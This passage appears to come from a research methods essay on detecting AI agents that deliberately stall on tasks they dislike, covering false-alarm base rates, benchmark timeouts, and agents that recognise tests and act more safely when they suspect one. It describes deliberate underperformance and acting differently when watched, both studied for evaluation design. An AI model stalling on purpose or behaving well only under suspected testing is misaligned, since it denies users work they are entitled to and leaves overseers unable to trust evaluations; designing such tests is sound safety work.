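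Even a low false-alarm rate can make most findings wrong if stalling is rare. Suppose the criteria catch 80% of the agents that researchers told to stall and wrongly flag 4% of the agents that were blocked. A company applies them to 1,000 late jobs, where agents stalled on 100 and were blocked on 900. It flags 80 stalled jobs and 36 blocked ones, so 31% of its findings are wrong. If agents stalled on only 20 jobs and were blocked on the other 980, it flags 16 stalled jobs and 39 blocked ones, so 71% of its findings are wrong. Agents that stall on instruction may be easier to catch than agents that stall for other reasons, in which case the share of wrong findings would be even higher.

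### Time limits that hide stalling

A completion score does not show why an agent failed, and when there is a time limit, one possible reason is that the agent was too slow. *PAST-Bench* (2026), for example, gives zero to any run that times out or crashes and does not rerun it.

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) and found that more than half of the failed runs were timeouts. In some harnesses, the share reached about 68%. When they allowed more time, a 20-point gap between harnesses running GPT-5.4 disappeared, so much of the apparent difference in ability was a difference in speed. A test of stalling should therefore use the same harness for every run, since a slow harness could make a willing model look unwilling.

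An agent can also have a correct result when its time runs out. *Harness or Model?* (2026) reports that 22 of the 81 runs that reached a 20-minute limit had already produced a code change that passed the tests. For the server job, the researchers should check the new server at the cut-off and record why each run ended. An agent that has copied every record and is rechecking them has not refused, even if the harness reports a timeout.

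The gap also depends on the time limit. At hour 10 the disliked runs are 30 points behind, but by hour 20, with the notice, 85 of them have finished. If 2 of the 3 unfinished neutral runs without obstacles also finish by then, the neutral total is 92 and the gap is only 7 points. The researchers should choose which hours to compare before seeing the results, so that they can't pick whichever hour gives the most striking gap.

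### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. *SayDo* (2026) tests whether models controlling simulated robots carry out hazardous instructions. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of runs were unsafe when its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of its other runs. Suspicion may not have caused this difference, because the scenarios that looked most like tests may have differed in other ways.

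Evidence is mixed on whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly, and another in which doing so had at most small effects on answers. Models may recognise a test without writing anything about it, so searching the trace for the word "test" can miss cases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this the blind spot of any behavioural test, and reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model that seemed to recognise its evaluation.

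If suspicion of a test speeds up the neutral and disliked runs equally, the matched design may still reveal the gap between them. But the casino purpose may itself make the agent suspect a test. The agent would then speed up only in the disliked version, and the test would underestimate the delay.

*ShutdownMod* offers a way to check whether a scenario looks like a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. Including the shutdown exchange raised the average score for SWE-chat recordings of ordinary work from 0.43 to 0.79. However, real conversations in a separate collection scored 0.81, so these judges can give high scores to transcripts that aren't tests. The same judges could read the server transcripts before and after the purpose appears, and again after the notice. A much higher score for the casino version would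 be a reason to find a less conspicuous purpose.

Recordings of real work looked less like tests than benchmark tasks did, so basing the server job on a real company's past transfers would help. However, a recording can supply only the start of a delay test. Once the agent takes over, it needs working copies of both servers and enough time to stall.
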